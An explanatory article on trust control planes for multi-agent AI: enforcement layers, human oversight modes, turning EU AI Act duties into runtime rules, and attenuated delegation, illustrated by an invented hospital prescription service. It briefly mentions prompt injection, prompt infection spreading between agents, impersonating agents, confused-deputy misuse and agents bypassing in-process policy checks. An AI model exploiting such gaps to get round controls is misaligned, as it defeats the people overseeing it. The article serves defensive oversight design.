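# Trust control planes for agentic AI: keeping people in charge of multi-agent systems

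## What a trust control plane is

A trust control plane is a layer of software, separate from the AI agents it governs, that decides what each agent may do, sends some decisions to people, records what happened and can stop the agents. The name is recent, and the people who use it disagree about what it covers. The underlying ideas come from computer networking and from security research that goes back to the early 1970s.

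An agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to complete a task. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software executes the request by, for example, looking up a record, sending a message or changing a database entry. The result goes back to the model, which picks its next step. Older agents mostly ran scripted routines such as retrieving or summarising documents. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of 180 studies, describes a newer pattern in which agents with specialised roles, such as planner, coder and analyst, divide a task and share context as they work. A group of agents that pass tasks, information or permissions to one another is called a multi-agent system.

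The tool call is the natural place to put a control because it is where text turns into an effect. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's wrong tool call can do harm without a person acting on it. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for companies, describes this as a shift "from output review to action control".

### An invented example

As an example, an imaginary hospital uses five agents to renew repeat prescriptions. Its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A coordinator picks up each request and assigns the steps. A record reader fetches the patient's medication list and recent test results. An interaction checker compares the drug with the patient's other medicines. An order writer enters the renewal in the pharmacy system, and a messenger then tells the patient.

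The service handles 1,200 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. Each request produces five tool calls, one of which is an order that results in someone receiving a drug. That makes 6,000 tool calls a day, including 1,200 orders.

The three pharmacists who oversee the service each have six hours a day for review, or 18 hours in total. If they divided that time evenly, they would have 54 seconds per order, or just under 11 seconds per tool call. That is barely enough time to open a chart, so they cannot review everything properly. Software has to approve or reject most of the calls, and someone has to decide which calls to leave to it.

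### Control plane and data plane

A network router forwards packets of data and works out where they should go. Engineers call the part that forwards packets the data plane and the part that builds the routing table the control plane. Software-defined networking separated the two further by giving the forwarding hardware a standard abstraction and moving the control logic into separate software. In *SDN*, a 2015 terminology document from an internet research group, Haleplidis and colleagues credit this separation with faster innovation in both planes.

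Writers on agents have borrowed this division almost unchanged. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* places each agent in the data plane, where it runs tasks and uses tools, and puts the control plane above it. Similarly, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a control and governance plane that determines what should happen, under whose authority and within which constraints, and a runtime plane that coordinates the approved work. In the prescription service, the order writer's call to the pharmacy system belongs to the data plane, while the control plane contains the rule that the order writer may renew a prescription but never start one.

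The analogy is imperfect because forwarding hardware follows its table mechanically, whereas an agent chooses its own next step and may find a route to its goal that nobody listed. Giving an agent a rule, for instance in its written instructions, does not ensure that it will comply. A control plane for agents therefore has to enforce its rules as well as issue them, and the designs draw on computer security for enforcement.

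### The reference monitor and zero trust

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat the study considered was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user running the program may do. The list can be pictured as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

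Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study showed how a real Honeywell system failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test exhaustively.

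The same test applies to agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) examines Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose core policy engine is a code library that runs in the same process as the agent. Such a library is easy to adopt and works with agents in several programming languages. But the rules and the agent share memory, so the toolkit cannot guarantee that the agent will never bypass the rules. *AgentKernel* presents a rival design, which this criticism helps to promote, but the objection follows directly from Anderson's requirements.

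Zero trust addresses a different weakness, which comes from defending only the edge of a network. Organisations used to give broad access to anyone already inside, so an intruder who breached the edge could move freely between systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assumes that an attacker is already present. Being on the company network is not enough to gain access. The system must authenticate and authorise each requester before it opens a session with a resource, and it should grant the least privilege the task needs.

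At an airport, passengers clear one checkpoint, and after that everyone in the boarding area is trusted. Zero trust is meant to shrink that trusted area by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protection. In a zero trust architecture, a policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource. These components communicate over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries application traffic, so security designers were already using these networking terms before anyone applied them to agents.

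Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends the logic by moving the decision from the request to each step an agent takes. The order writer's next order should be checked before it enters the pharmacy system, even if the order writer runs on the hospital's own servers and had permission to read a record a moment ago.

### An unsettled term

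IBM defines an agent control plane as the system that "deploys, operates, monitors and governs AI agents across an organization". The capabilities it lists include access control and policy enforcement, but also request routing, shared memory, and agent versioning and release. IBM includes human review only as a best practice, for high-risk or ambiguous cases.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, uses the term even more broadly. In *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, its chief executive, Reavis (2026), includes identity, authorisation, orchestration, runtime behaviour and trust in the control plane. He also organises training, certification and advice for company boards around it, so the term covers an institutional programme as well as software.

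NHIMG, which publishes on the security of non-human identities (the accounts and credentials that software uses), has the narrowest definition and the one closest to the full phrase. It defines an "AI trust control plane" as the enforcement layer that turns governance intent into decisions while the system runs. It acknowledges that definitions vary between vendors and warns against the most common misuse, a dashboard that lets staff watch the agents but enforces no rules. An academic proposal, *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), focuses instead on people, and its first criterion bars the system from completing any high-risk action without human control.

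A product that routes requests, stores memory and manages releases is a large piece of software. If the same code also decides permissions, it is open to Anderson's objection that nobody can test it completely. A purely technical enforcement layer can be small, but it may not settle who approves hard cases and who is accountable for them. The working definition has six functions, with enforcement at the core. It also includes people and records, but leaves out the general work of running agents.

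| Function | What the layer does | In the prescription service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Establishes which agent is acting and on whose behalf | Distinguishes the order writer from the messenger and ties each call to a patient's request |
| Authority | Limits what that agent may do | Lets the order writer renew existing prescriptions only |
| Checks | Examines a plan or action before it proceeds | Blocks a renewal whose dose differs from the current prescription |
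| Human decisions | Sends selected actions to a person | Holds an order for a pharmacist when the interaction checker raises a warning |
| Records | Keeps an account of who acted, under which rule and with what result | Links the order to the request, the checks and any approval |
| Intervention | Stops agents and, where possible, restores the earlier state | Withdraws the order writer's credentials and cancels orders still waiting in the pharmacy |

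The controls that *AGL-1* lists for agents fit fairly easily under these headings. They include lists of permitted tools, rules for delegated authority, approval checkpoints, escalation paths, interrupt mechanisms, rollback procedures and audit trails.

### Actions and dispositions

A trust control plane governs what an agent does, but it does not change the model or the tendencies it acquired in training. Tallam states that the architecture can block a forbidden action that a model proposes, but that inaccurate summaries are outside its scope.

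An advantage of this is that the control plane can block a request without determining why the agent made it. The agent may have made a mistake, followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a document it read (a prompt injection), or pursued an aim of the model's own that its developers never intended. If the order writer has no authority to start a new prescription, the attempt fails in all three cases, provided that the check always runs.

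The corresponding weakness is that permission checks miss errors an agent makes within its authority. Suppose the record reader misses a note that a doctor has stopped a patient's blood thinner, and the order writer renews the prescription. The right agent has made a well-formed call that it is authorized to make, so a check on permissions alone will let it through. To catch the error, a pharmacist or another automated check has to compare the order with the chart. Blocking an action also doesn't change the model's tendency to attempt it, so the same model may try again later, perhaps by another route.

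The control plane must also be secure. Tallam treats the component that makes the decisions as trusted and leaves its compromise out of the main list of threats. That is a reasonable way to define the problem, but a hospital that gathers its permissions in one place also gives attackers a single target.

### In command, in the loop, on the loop

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to human oversight: human in command, human in the loop and human on the loop. Writers mostly agree on what the last two mean. A human in the loop must decide on an action before an agent can take it. A human on the loop monitors agents as they act without waiting for a decision, and can step in.

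"Human in command" has at least two meanings. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses it for a higher level, at which people determine how the system functions overall. At a London conference in September 2026, according to an account on Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used it for an arrangement in which an agent prepares the work, such as a contract negotiation, but takes no binding action without a person's sign-off. Others call nearly the same arrangement "human in the loop", a phrase Shah kept for a person who works alongside the agent and redirects it. The higher-level meaning is more useful because the other two terms do not cover it. In the hospital, the people in command decide whether to run the service and which drugs it may renew.

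One service can use more than one mode. The hospital might hold every opioid renewal until a pharmacist approves it and let routine blood-pressure tablets go through under monitoring. Requiring approval takes up the 54 seconds per order, and people who approve hundreds of similar items tend to stop reading them. Monitoring saves that time but lets errors accumulate. With an order every 24 seconds, a pharmacist who takes ten minutes to notice a fault may find 25 faulty orders already in the system.

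### What several agents add

Most of this would apply to a single agent, but with several, authority passes through intermediaries. A patient's request goes to the coordinator, which instructs the order writer, which calls the pharmacy system. Tallam observes that existing authorisation software typically checks only the most recent caller and discards the rest of this delegation chain. The pharmacy system can then verify the order writer but cannot check whether anybody requested the renewal. Messages between agents are also a risk. Raza and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next much as a computer virus does, and they warn that an attacker with a stolen key could pose as a trusted agent and issue commands.

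Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful result. In Tallam's standard case, an agent is allowed to read a confidential document and is also allowed to send messages to an outside address. Doing one after the other is a leak, but software that checks each call separately will approve both. In the prescription service, different agents take these steps. The record reader opens the chart, and the messenger sends a message outside the service. To catch the leak, the control plane has to keep a record of what one agent has read and check it before allowing another to send a message.

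Finally, the record of a single action can be split among the network firewall, the identity provider, the device and the data store, each with only part of the context. With several agents, there are more records to piece together. The pharmacy system shows an order, the interaction checker's output contains the reason for it, and the coordinator has the original request. Tallam proposes a single evidence record that links a decision to everything done to carry it out. The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Tallam, who writes from a company address, reports that the core of the policy engine passed its own tests, including one on reconstructing events from the records, but leaves a trial of the full system against live agents as the next step.

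## Turning legal duties and internal policies into enforceable rules

Before anyone can build the checks in a trust control plane, someone has to write down what the system must guarantee. These requirements come from law, official guidance and the organisation's own policies, and most are too loose for software to apply. For example, a hospital may have a duty to keep its prescription service under effective human oversight. The word "effective" is too vague for software to test, but software can check whether a pharmacist has approved an order. Turning the duty into this check takes several choices, and each can lose part of what the duty meant.

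### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but the duties most relevant to a control plane apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that bought the prescription service would be its deployer.

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and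 who verified the result. For a prescription service, the supplier and the hospital would have to work out for themselves which events to log.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces, and be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

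Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it allows a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. Remote biometric identification is again the exception, because a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Software could enforce part of the two-person rule by requiring confirmations from two different accounts, but it could not tell from the accounts whether both people were competent.

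The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The prescription service makes 6,000 tool calls a day, so logging all of them would produce about 1.1 million entries in six months.

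None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services have until 2 December 2027. AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates has until 2 August 2028. Those products include medical devices, so the later date could apply to the prescription service if the law treats it as one.

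The classification of a stand-alone system depends on its purpose and on how an organisation actually uses it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, few teams have put their classification decision in writing. A hospital should do so before it designs anything that depends on that decision. The three articles also contain no separate rules for agents, or for several agents working together, so the hospital would have to decide whether its five agents form one system, with one set of logs and one way to stop it, or several.

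### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore has non-binding guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026, released version 1.5 in May and updated that version on 5 June. MDDI's ministry announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures to organisations.

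The framework is more specific about checkpoints than the AI Act. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment. It also recommends checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for any limits that users set for their own agents. If no supervisor is reachable, the software should deny the action by default. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in an agent's prompt.

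IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities among an organisation's leaders, product teams, security staff and users. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. If it is tied to a supervising agent, the organisation still has to trace the link up to a person or department, because software cannot be held accountable for a mistake.

IMDA warns that agents in a multi-agent system may interpret the same request differently or work towards conflicting goals. A customer-support agent might offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks any refund above a threshold. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict. The framework suggests that organisations have agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and limit the memory that agents share.

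In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, turned a judgment about risk into permissions for the agent that handles its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve a fix. It does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the company gave the agent the right permissions.

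American work on agents is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme of standards and guidance in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the programme, which covers security, agents' identity and their ability to work with other systems. The law firm Pillsbury reports that CAISI planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform "potential guidance", and describes a separate NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. This work could help to establish which agent acted and on whose authority, but the consultation and concept paper are not binding and give designers no checkpoints to implement.

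IDMWORKS argues that even voluntary guidance tends to become the standard of reasonable care, though as an identity-management vendor it stands to gain from early spending. Multi-agent systems may not yet have much established practice on which to base such a standard. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, drawing on frameworks from several jurisdictions and on developers' own practices. They found that some of the practices were well established, but that those for multi-agent systems were still being researched.

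### From a duty to a control

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning such texts into working controls. It starts from management standards and NIST's voluntary risk framework rather than the AI Act, but these documents pose the same problem. An organisation can satisfy a governance standard and still run an agent without meaningful controls, because the standard describes how to manage risk but contains no rules that software can execute.

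Koch sorts requirements into four layers. The top layer contains the objective, its owner and any thresholds or exceptions. Design-time controls determine which tools, data and credentials an agent receives. Runtime controls allow, block, delay or change the agent's actions as it works, or send them to a person. The assurance layer consists of later audits, incident reviews and monitoring. One requirement may need controls in several layers, and ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

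To sort a requirement, the organisation first rewrites it as a control with seven parts, which Koch writes as κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. His main example is a company whose procurement agent compares quotes and drafts purchase orders, under a policy that purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval. The amount is illustrative and comes from no standard. The seven parts of that policy could look like this:

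| Part | Meaning | In the purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The procurement agent |
| x | The type of action | Creating a purchase order |
| r | The resource or outside effect under protection | The company's money |
| φ | The condition that matters | The order exceeds EUR 5,000 |
| δ | The control's decision | Hold the order for a person |
| ε | The evidence it produces | An approval token with the requester's identity and the time |
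| o | The accountable owner | The head of procurement |

The next step is to judge whether software can enforce the control while the agent runs. A rule is a good candidate if checking it after the action would be too late, mistakes are hard to undo, and the software can observe everything it needs beforehand. The rule should also be unambiguous and require little social or ethical judgment, and enforcing it should leave a clear record of what the control did. Koch presents these criteria as heuristics, with no weights or pass mark, so two organisations could score the same rule differently.

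Finally, every control needs a type of evidence and an accountable owner. Without them, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a rule ran or who should correct it.

### Spending limits and fair treatment of suppliers

The EUR 5,000 rule scores well because the agent's draft order contains the amount and the software can hold the order before any money is committed. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders also scores well, because the software can check the vendor against a list. Koch also recommends limiting the agent's access beforehand to procurement tools and the approved vendor directory, which gives the runtime check fewer ways to fail.

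A precise threshold can still leave gaps. If the agent needs EUR 9,000 worth of laptops and places two orders of EUR 4,500, neither order reaches the limit, so no person reviews them. The same thing could happen if two agents placed one order each, even if neither was trying to avoid review. To close the gap, the company has to define what counts as one purchase, such as all orders to one vendor within a week, and the control plane has to keep a running total across agents. Koch similarly asks whether a control can take account of earlier steps and the actions of other agents that were handed the work.

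The company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge. This requirement is harder to turn into a rule, and Koch rates it low for runtime enforcement. Software could easily enforce a limit of 40 per cent of orders per supplier, but that would measure concentration, not fairness. A supplier with the best prices and delivery record might deserve 60 per cent, and the agent could mistreat a small supplier while keeping every share below the limit.

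Koch therefore addresses fairness through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions, with an audit report, a standard form of explanation and a register of exceptions as evidence. Two other requirements fall between these cases. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs requires both issuing the right credentials and checking each use. Making its actions attributable requires recording them as they happen and reviewing them later.

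### When is a dose different?

The prescription service offers a test of the method. Its earlier rule blocked any renewal at a dose different from the current prescription. Suppose the hospital now relaxes this and adopts a policy that a pharmacist must approve any change of dose. (Whether a pharmacist may authorise the change or must go back to the doctor depends on the rules of the sector.)

Koch's seven parts are easy to fill in. When the order writer submits a renewal to the pharmacy system, the control compares its dose with the current one. If they differ, the control holds the order until a pharmacist decides, then stores the signed decision with the order. The chief pharmacist owns the rule. The rule seems very well suited to runtime enforcement, since taking a drug cannot be undone and both doses are in the hospital's systems. The software only has to detect that the dose has changed,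 and the pharmacist uses clinical judgment to decide whether the new dose is right.

The trouble is that the hospital has not defined "change of dose", so whoever writes the software will do it instead. A programmer might compare the strength of the tablets, the total amount per day, or the amount taken each time together with the number of times a day. For a patient who currently takes one ordinary 10 mg tablet once a day, these definitions give different results:

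| Proposed renewal | Compare tablet strength | Compare daily total | Compare amount and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 5 mg tablets, once a day | Hold | Pass | Pass |
| One 10 mg tablet, twice a day | Pass | Hold | Hold |
| One 5 mg tablet, twice a day | Hold | Pass | Hold |
| One slow-release 10 mg tablet, once a day | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Comparing tablet strength is the worst choice. It sends a harmless substitution of two small tablets for one large one to a pharmacist, but lets a doubled daily dose through. Comparing the daily total catches the doubling but misses a change in how the patient takes the drug. All three definitions miss the switch to a slow-release tablet, which delivers the same 10 mg at a different rate. A usable definition would include the drug, its form and route, the amount per dose and the timing. The software would send any instruction it could not interpret,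 such as "one or two when needed", to a pharmacist.

The hospital also has to specify which prescription the software should compare the order against. Suppose a doctor halved the dose in a letter last week and nobody updated the medication list. A renewal at the old dose matches the list, so the rule allows it even though it contradicts the doctor's latest instruction. Staff have to enter dose changes in the list before the service can rely on it, and better comparison code will not change that.

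The logs would not reveal a bad definition, because they would show only that the software held every change it recognised and that a pharmacist approved each one before release. Pharmacists would have to check a sample of the orders it let through to find the changes it missed. Koch uses the term policy fidelity for this kind of test, which checks whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or reduces it to a misleading rule of thumb.

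The finished policy therefore depends on every layer. The chief pharmacist approves the definition, the system's designers deny the order writer permission to release held orders, the runtime check makes the comparison, and the sample shows whether the definition works.

### Do enforceable rules crowd out judgment?

One objection to this approach is that an organisation will attend to the duties it can automate and neglect the others. A blocked order triggers an alert and is counted in the monthly report, but an unfair ranking may go unrecorded until a supplier complains.

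Other attempts to put the law into measurable form give this worry some support. In *Zero-Trust for Agents*, Bouzoukas (2025) maps a set of technical controls to Article 14 and suggests, as a measure of oversight, that 95 per cent of dangerous actions should stop within about two seconds of detection. A hospital could test that, but Article 14 also requires the system to halt in a safe state. If the prescription service stopped within two seconds but left half its orders without dosing instructions, it would meet the target without meeting that requirement. Bouzoukas also argues that restricting an agent's permissions keeps it within its intended use, but the order writer that renewed a discontinued blood thinner never exceeded its permissions.

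Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to have competence, training, authority and support, yet IAPP reports that organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A control plane can confirm that an approval came from a pharmacist's account, but not that the pharmacist had adequate training or enough time to read the patient's chart. People may be less likely to ask about either when the approval records look tidy.

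Crowding out can also happen simply because reviewers run out of time. If 120 of the 1,200 daily orders change a dose and each of those takes nine minutes to examine, they use up the 18 hours pharmacists have for review each day. That leaves no time to ask whether the patients in the other 1,080 orders should still be taking their drugs.

But without the rule, the pharmacists would have less time for judgment, because they would spend some of their 54 seconds per order looking for dose changes that software can find. A well-defined rule lets them concentrate on whether a change is right. Koch's method also keeps fairness on the list, with its own owner and evidence, which is better than pretending that a cap on suppliers' shares ensures it.

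The objection therefore applies most to an organisation that stops work once its runtime rules are running. Koch has not tested the method on a real deployment, so his paper cannot show how often that happens. He proposes measuring both the accuracy of controls and the review work they create. A duty that needs judgment also needs people with the time to perform it and the power to change the system. For example, an audit of supplier rankings will achieve little if the auditor cannot have the ranking changed.

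The hospital could reserve three of its 18 hours for orders that the dose rule lets through, which is enough time to check 20 charts a day at nine minutes each. The remaining 15 hours would cover only 100 of the 120 dose changes, so the hospital would have to find more pharmacists, narrow the rule or let 20 patients wait.

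## Identifying agents and limiting the authority they delegate

The hospital can limit the order writer to renewing existing prescriptions. But this limit works only if the pharmacy system can verify that a request came from the order writer and on whose authority it was made. That requires a register of agents and a way to work out how much authority an agent has when it acts for someone else.

### A register of agents

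Each agent needs its own entry, with an accountable owner, a purpose, a credential and an expiry date. The hospital's register might look like this:

| Agent | Accountable owner | Purpose | System that accepts its credential | Entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Chief pharmacist | Assign the steps of a renewal | Task queue | 31 March |
| Record reader | Head of health records | Fetch medication lists and test results | Patient charts, read only | 31 March |
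| Interaction checker | Chief pharmacist | Compare a drug with the patient's other medicines | Drug-interaction database | 31 March |
| Order writer | Chief pharmacist | Enter renewals | Pharmacy system | 31 January |
| Messenger | Patient services manager | Tell patients the result | Text-message service | 31 March |

Staff can compare an agent's permissions with the purpose listed in its entry. If the messenger has access to the pharmacy system, they can see that something is wrong. The expiry date makes the owner confirm every few months that the hospital still needs the agent. If an owner leaves, the hospital should suspend the agent until someone else accepts responsibility for it.

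The credential should expire much sooner than the entry. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials that software replaces automatically. Anyone who copies a fixed API key, which works like a password for software, can use it until somebody changes it. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a draft on agent identity calls such keys "an antipattern".

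Agents can also create other agents as they work, faster than staff could fill in a form for each. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that automatically registers every agent and tool and gives each its own key. However, software cannot decide who should answer for an agent. One solution is for each new agent to have the same owner as the agent that created it, and an expiry date no later than that agent's.

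A common shortcut is to have several programs log in through one shared service account. If all five agents logged in as "renewals", that account would need every permission that any of them needs. The record reader, which handles text from many outside sources, could then enter drug orders. The pharmacy's log would show "renewals" next to every order, so an investigator could not tell whether the order writer had made a mistake or the record reader had followed a malicious instruction in a chart. Disabling the account would stop all five agents.

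Letting agents use a pharmacist's login is no better, because the log then records the agent's choices as the pharmacist's. King and colleagues want each agent to have an independent identity and to state separately whom it acts for.

### The confused deputy

Separate identities are not enough when one agent works for several people. Suppose only two of the hospital's three pharmacists are allowed to renew controlled drugs, such as opioids. The order writer serves all three, so its account in the pharmacy system has to allow controlled drugs. If the third pharmacist asks it to renew a morphine prescription and the pharmacy system checks only the order writer's account, the system will accept the order.

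Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who has less. Nobody has to steal a password, and the pharmacist may not realise that the request wasn't permitted.

Tallam's answer comes from capability theory, a branch of computer security in which authority takes the form of unforgeable tokens. Each token, called a capability, names a resource and grants the right to use it. Its holder can make a weaker token to pass on, but not a stronger one. A macaroon is a credential built on the same principle. Its holder can add conditions, such as "only until 13:00", but cannot remove them. Tallam calls the macaroon the model's closest ancestor and extends it mainly by giving each permission its own expiry time and showing the whole delegation chain to the software that makes the decision.

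### Authority over the whole chain

In security, a principal is whoever a system treats as making a request. Tallam replaces the single principal with a composite one, which lists everyone through whom the authority passed:

Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩, where πᵢ = (pᵢ, Kᵢ, tᵢ, τᵢ)

Here π₀ is the person or service where the authority starts, and πₙ is the agent about to act. For each member of the chain, pᵢ is its identity, Kᵢ the set of permissions it holds, tᵢ the time of the delegation and τᵢ how long the delegation lasts. The main rule is that each set must fit inside the one before it:

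Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

Tallam calls this attenuation. If an agent tries to pass on a permission it does not hold, the software rejects the delegation as malformed without consulting any policy, so a badly written policy cannot let the permission through. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposed authorisation system, has the same rule and adds limits on which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. The hospital could let the coordinator delegate to the order writer and forbid the order writer to delegate to anyone.

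The effective authority of the agent at the end of the chain is then:

K*(Π) = K′₀ ∩ K′₁ ∩ … ∩ K′ₙ

K*(Π) is the effective authority, and K′ᵢ is the set Kᵢ after the software removes expired permissions. The intersection, ∩, keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. If every delegation obeyed the attenuation rule and nothing expired, the intersection would equal the last set. The calculation is useful because permissions expire at different times.

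### One pharmacist's shift

Suppose the pharmacist who is not allowed to renew controlled drugs is covering ordinary renewals until 13:00. A patient's request starts the work, but the authority to do it comes from the pharmacist, who delegates it to the coordinator, which delegates it to the order writer.

| | Received at | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 09:00 | Renew ordinary drugs for four hours; read prescriptions, cancel orders and approve dose changes for eight hours |
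| Coordinator | 11:00 | Renew ordinary drugs, read prescriptions and cancel orders for four hours |
| Order writer | 12:30 | Renew ordinary drugs and read prescriptions for one hour |

The pharmacist keeps the power to approve dose changes, and the coordinator keeps the power to cancel orders. Applying the formula before and after 13:00 gives:

| | Effective authority at 12:45 | Effective authority at 13:15 |
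|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Renew ordinary drugs, read prescriptions, cancel orders, approve dose changes | Read prescriptions, cancel orders, approve dose changes |
| Coordinator | Renew ordinary drugs, read prescriptions, cancel orders | Read prescriptions, cancel orders |
| Order writer | Renew ordinary drugs, read prescriptions | Read prescriptions |

Controlled drugs are not listed anywhere, even though the order writer's account allows them when it works for the other two pharmacists. So the morphine renewal fails at any time of day.

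The pharmacist's permission to renew ordinary drugs expires at 13:00, and both agents lose it then too. The coordinator's own delegation lasts until 15:00 and the order writer's until 13:30, so a pharmacy system that checked only the most recent credential, the order writer's, would accept renewals for another half hour. At one order every 24 seconds, it would accept 75 orders in that time.

Tallam requires that a delegation last no longer than the one above it, but defines the limit as a duration. The coordinator's four hours meet that requirement even though they began two hours after the pharmacist's and would therefore end two hours too late. Taking the intersection of the two permissions catches this. Giving every permission a fixed end time, such as 13:00, would make the mismatch visible from the start.

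If the coordinator hands over 100 renewals at 12:30, the order writer will complete 75 by 13:00, when the delegated authority expires, and fail on the remaining 25. Neither agent can extend its own authority, so a pharmacist whose permission is still valid has to delegate again. Tallam forbids open-ended delegations and handles long tasks by renewing the authority at intervals and recording each renewal.

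A harder case is an order that the order writer submitted at 12:58 but the pharmacy hasn't yet filled. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, warns that delayed operations may outlast their approvals. The hospital has to decide whether the authority must be valid when an agent submits the order, when the pharmacy fills it, or both.

### What the intersection misses

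A permission can be withdrawn before it expires. In Tallam's model, Kᵢ represents what a person or agent held at the moment of delegation. If the hospital suspended the pharmacist at 11:30, the renewal permission would still count until 13:00 under the formula alone. *AgentCap* addresses this by checking every link in the chain for revocation each time, rather than relying on an earlier result. How quickly a withdrawal reaches every system is a separate problem.

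The coordinator never enters orders itself, but it must also hold the renewal permission to pass it on. A compromised coordinator could try to use the permission directly. The pharmacy system can guard against this by using the register to refuse any order that doesn't come from the order writer's own credential.

An intersection also does not keep the running total needed for split purchase orders. A manager with EUR 5,000 left could let two agents spend that much each without breaking the attenuation rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves each amount from the shared total before issuing a single-use credential. The system also looks up an agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human staff, so a company would not have to maintain two versions of who may spend what.

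The evidence for the model itself comes from Tallam's own test software. It generated 5,000 random chains of up to six delegations and computed the correct intersection every time. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the sender did not hold. Average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 microseconds, so the calculation would not noticeably slow an agent down. These results show that the code follows the definition, but they cannot show whether an organisation has put the right permissions in the sets.

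### Verifying the caller

The calculation also depends on the delegation chain being genuine. If the record reader could claim to be the order writer, or invent a delegation from a pharmacist, intersecting the permission sets correctly would not protect anyone, because the sets would be false.

Digital signatures let the receiver of a request confirm which agent signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Each agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The agent signs the request with its private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. Rajagopalan and Rao store the public keys in a registry that every receiver can consult.

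In their design, the order writer would sign the details of a renewal together with an identifier for the policy that governs it. The pharmacy system would then make three checks:

1. It looks up the order writer's public key and verifies the signature. If someone has changed 10 mg to 100 mg on the way, this check fails.
2. It confirms that the policy named in the request is the one the order writer signed, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
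3. It fetches the relevant policies from its own trusted store and tests the request against all of them.

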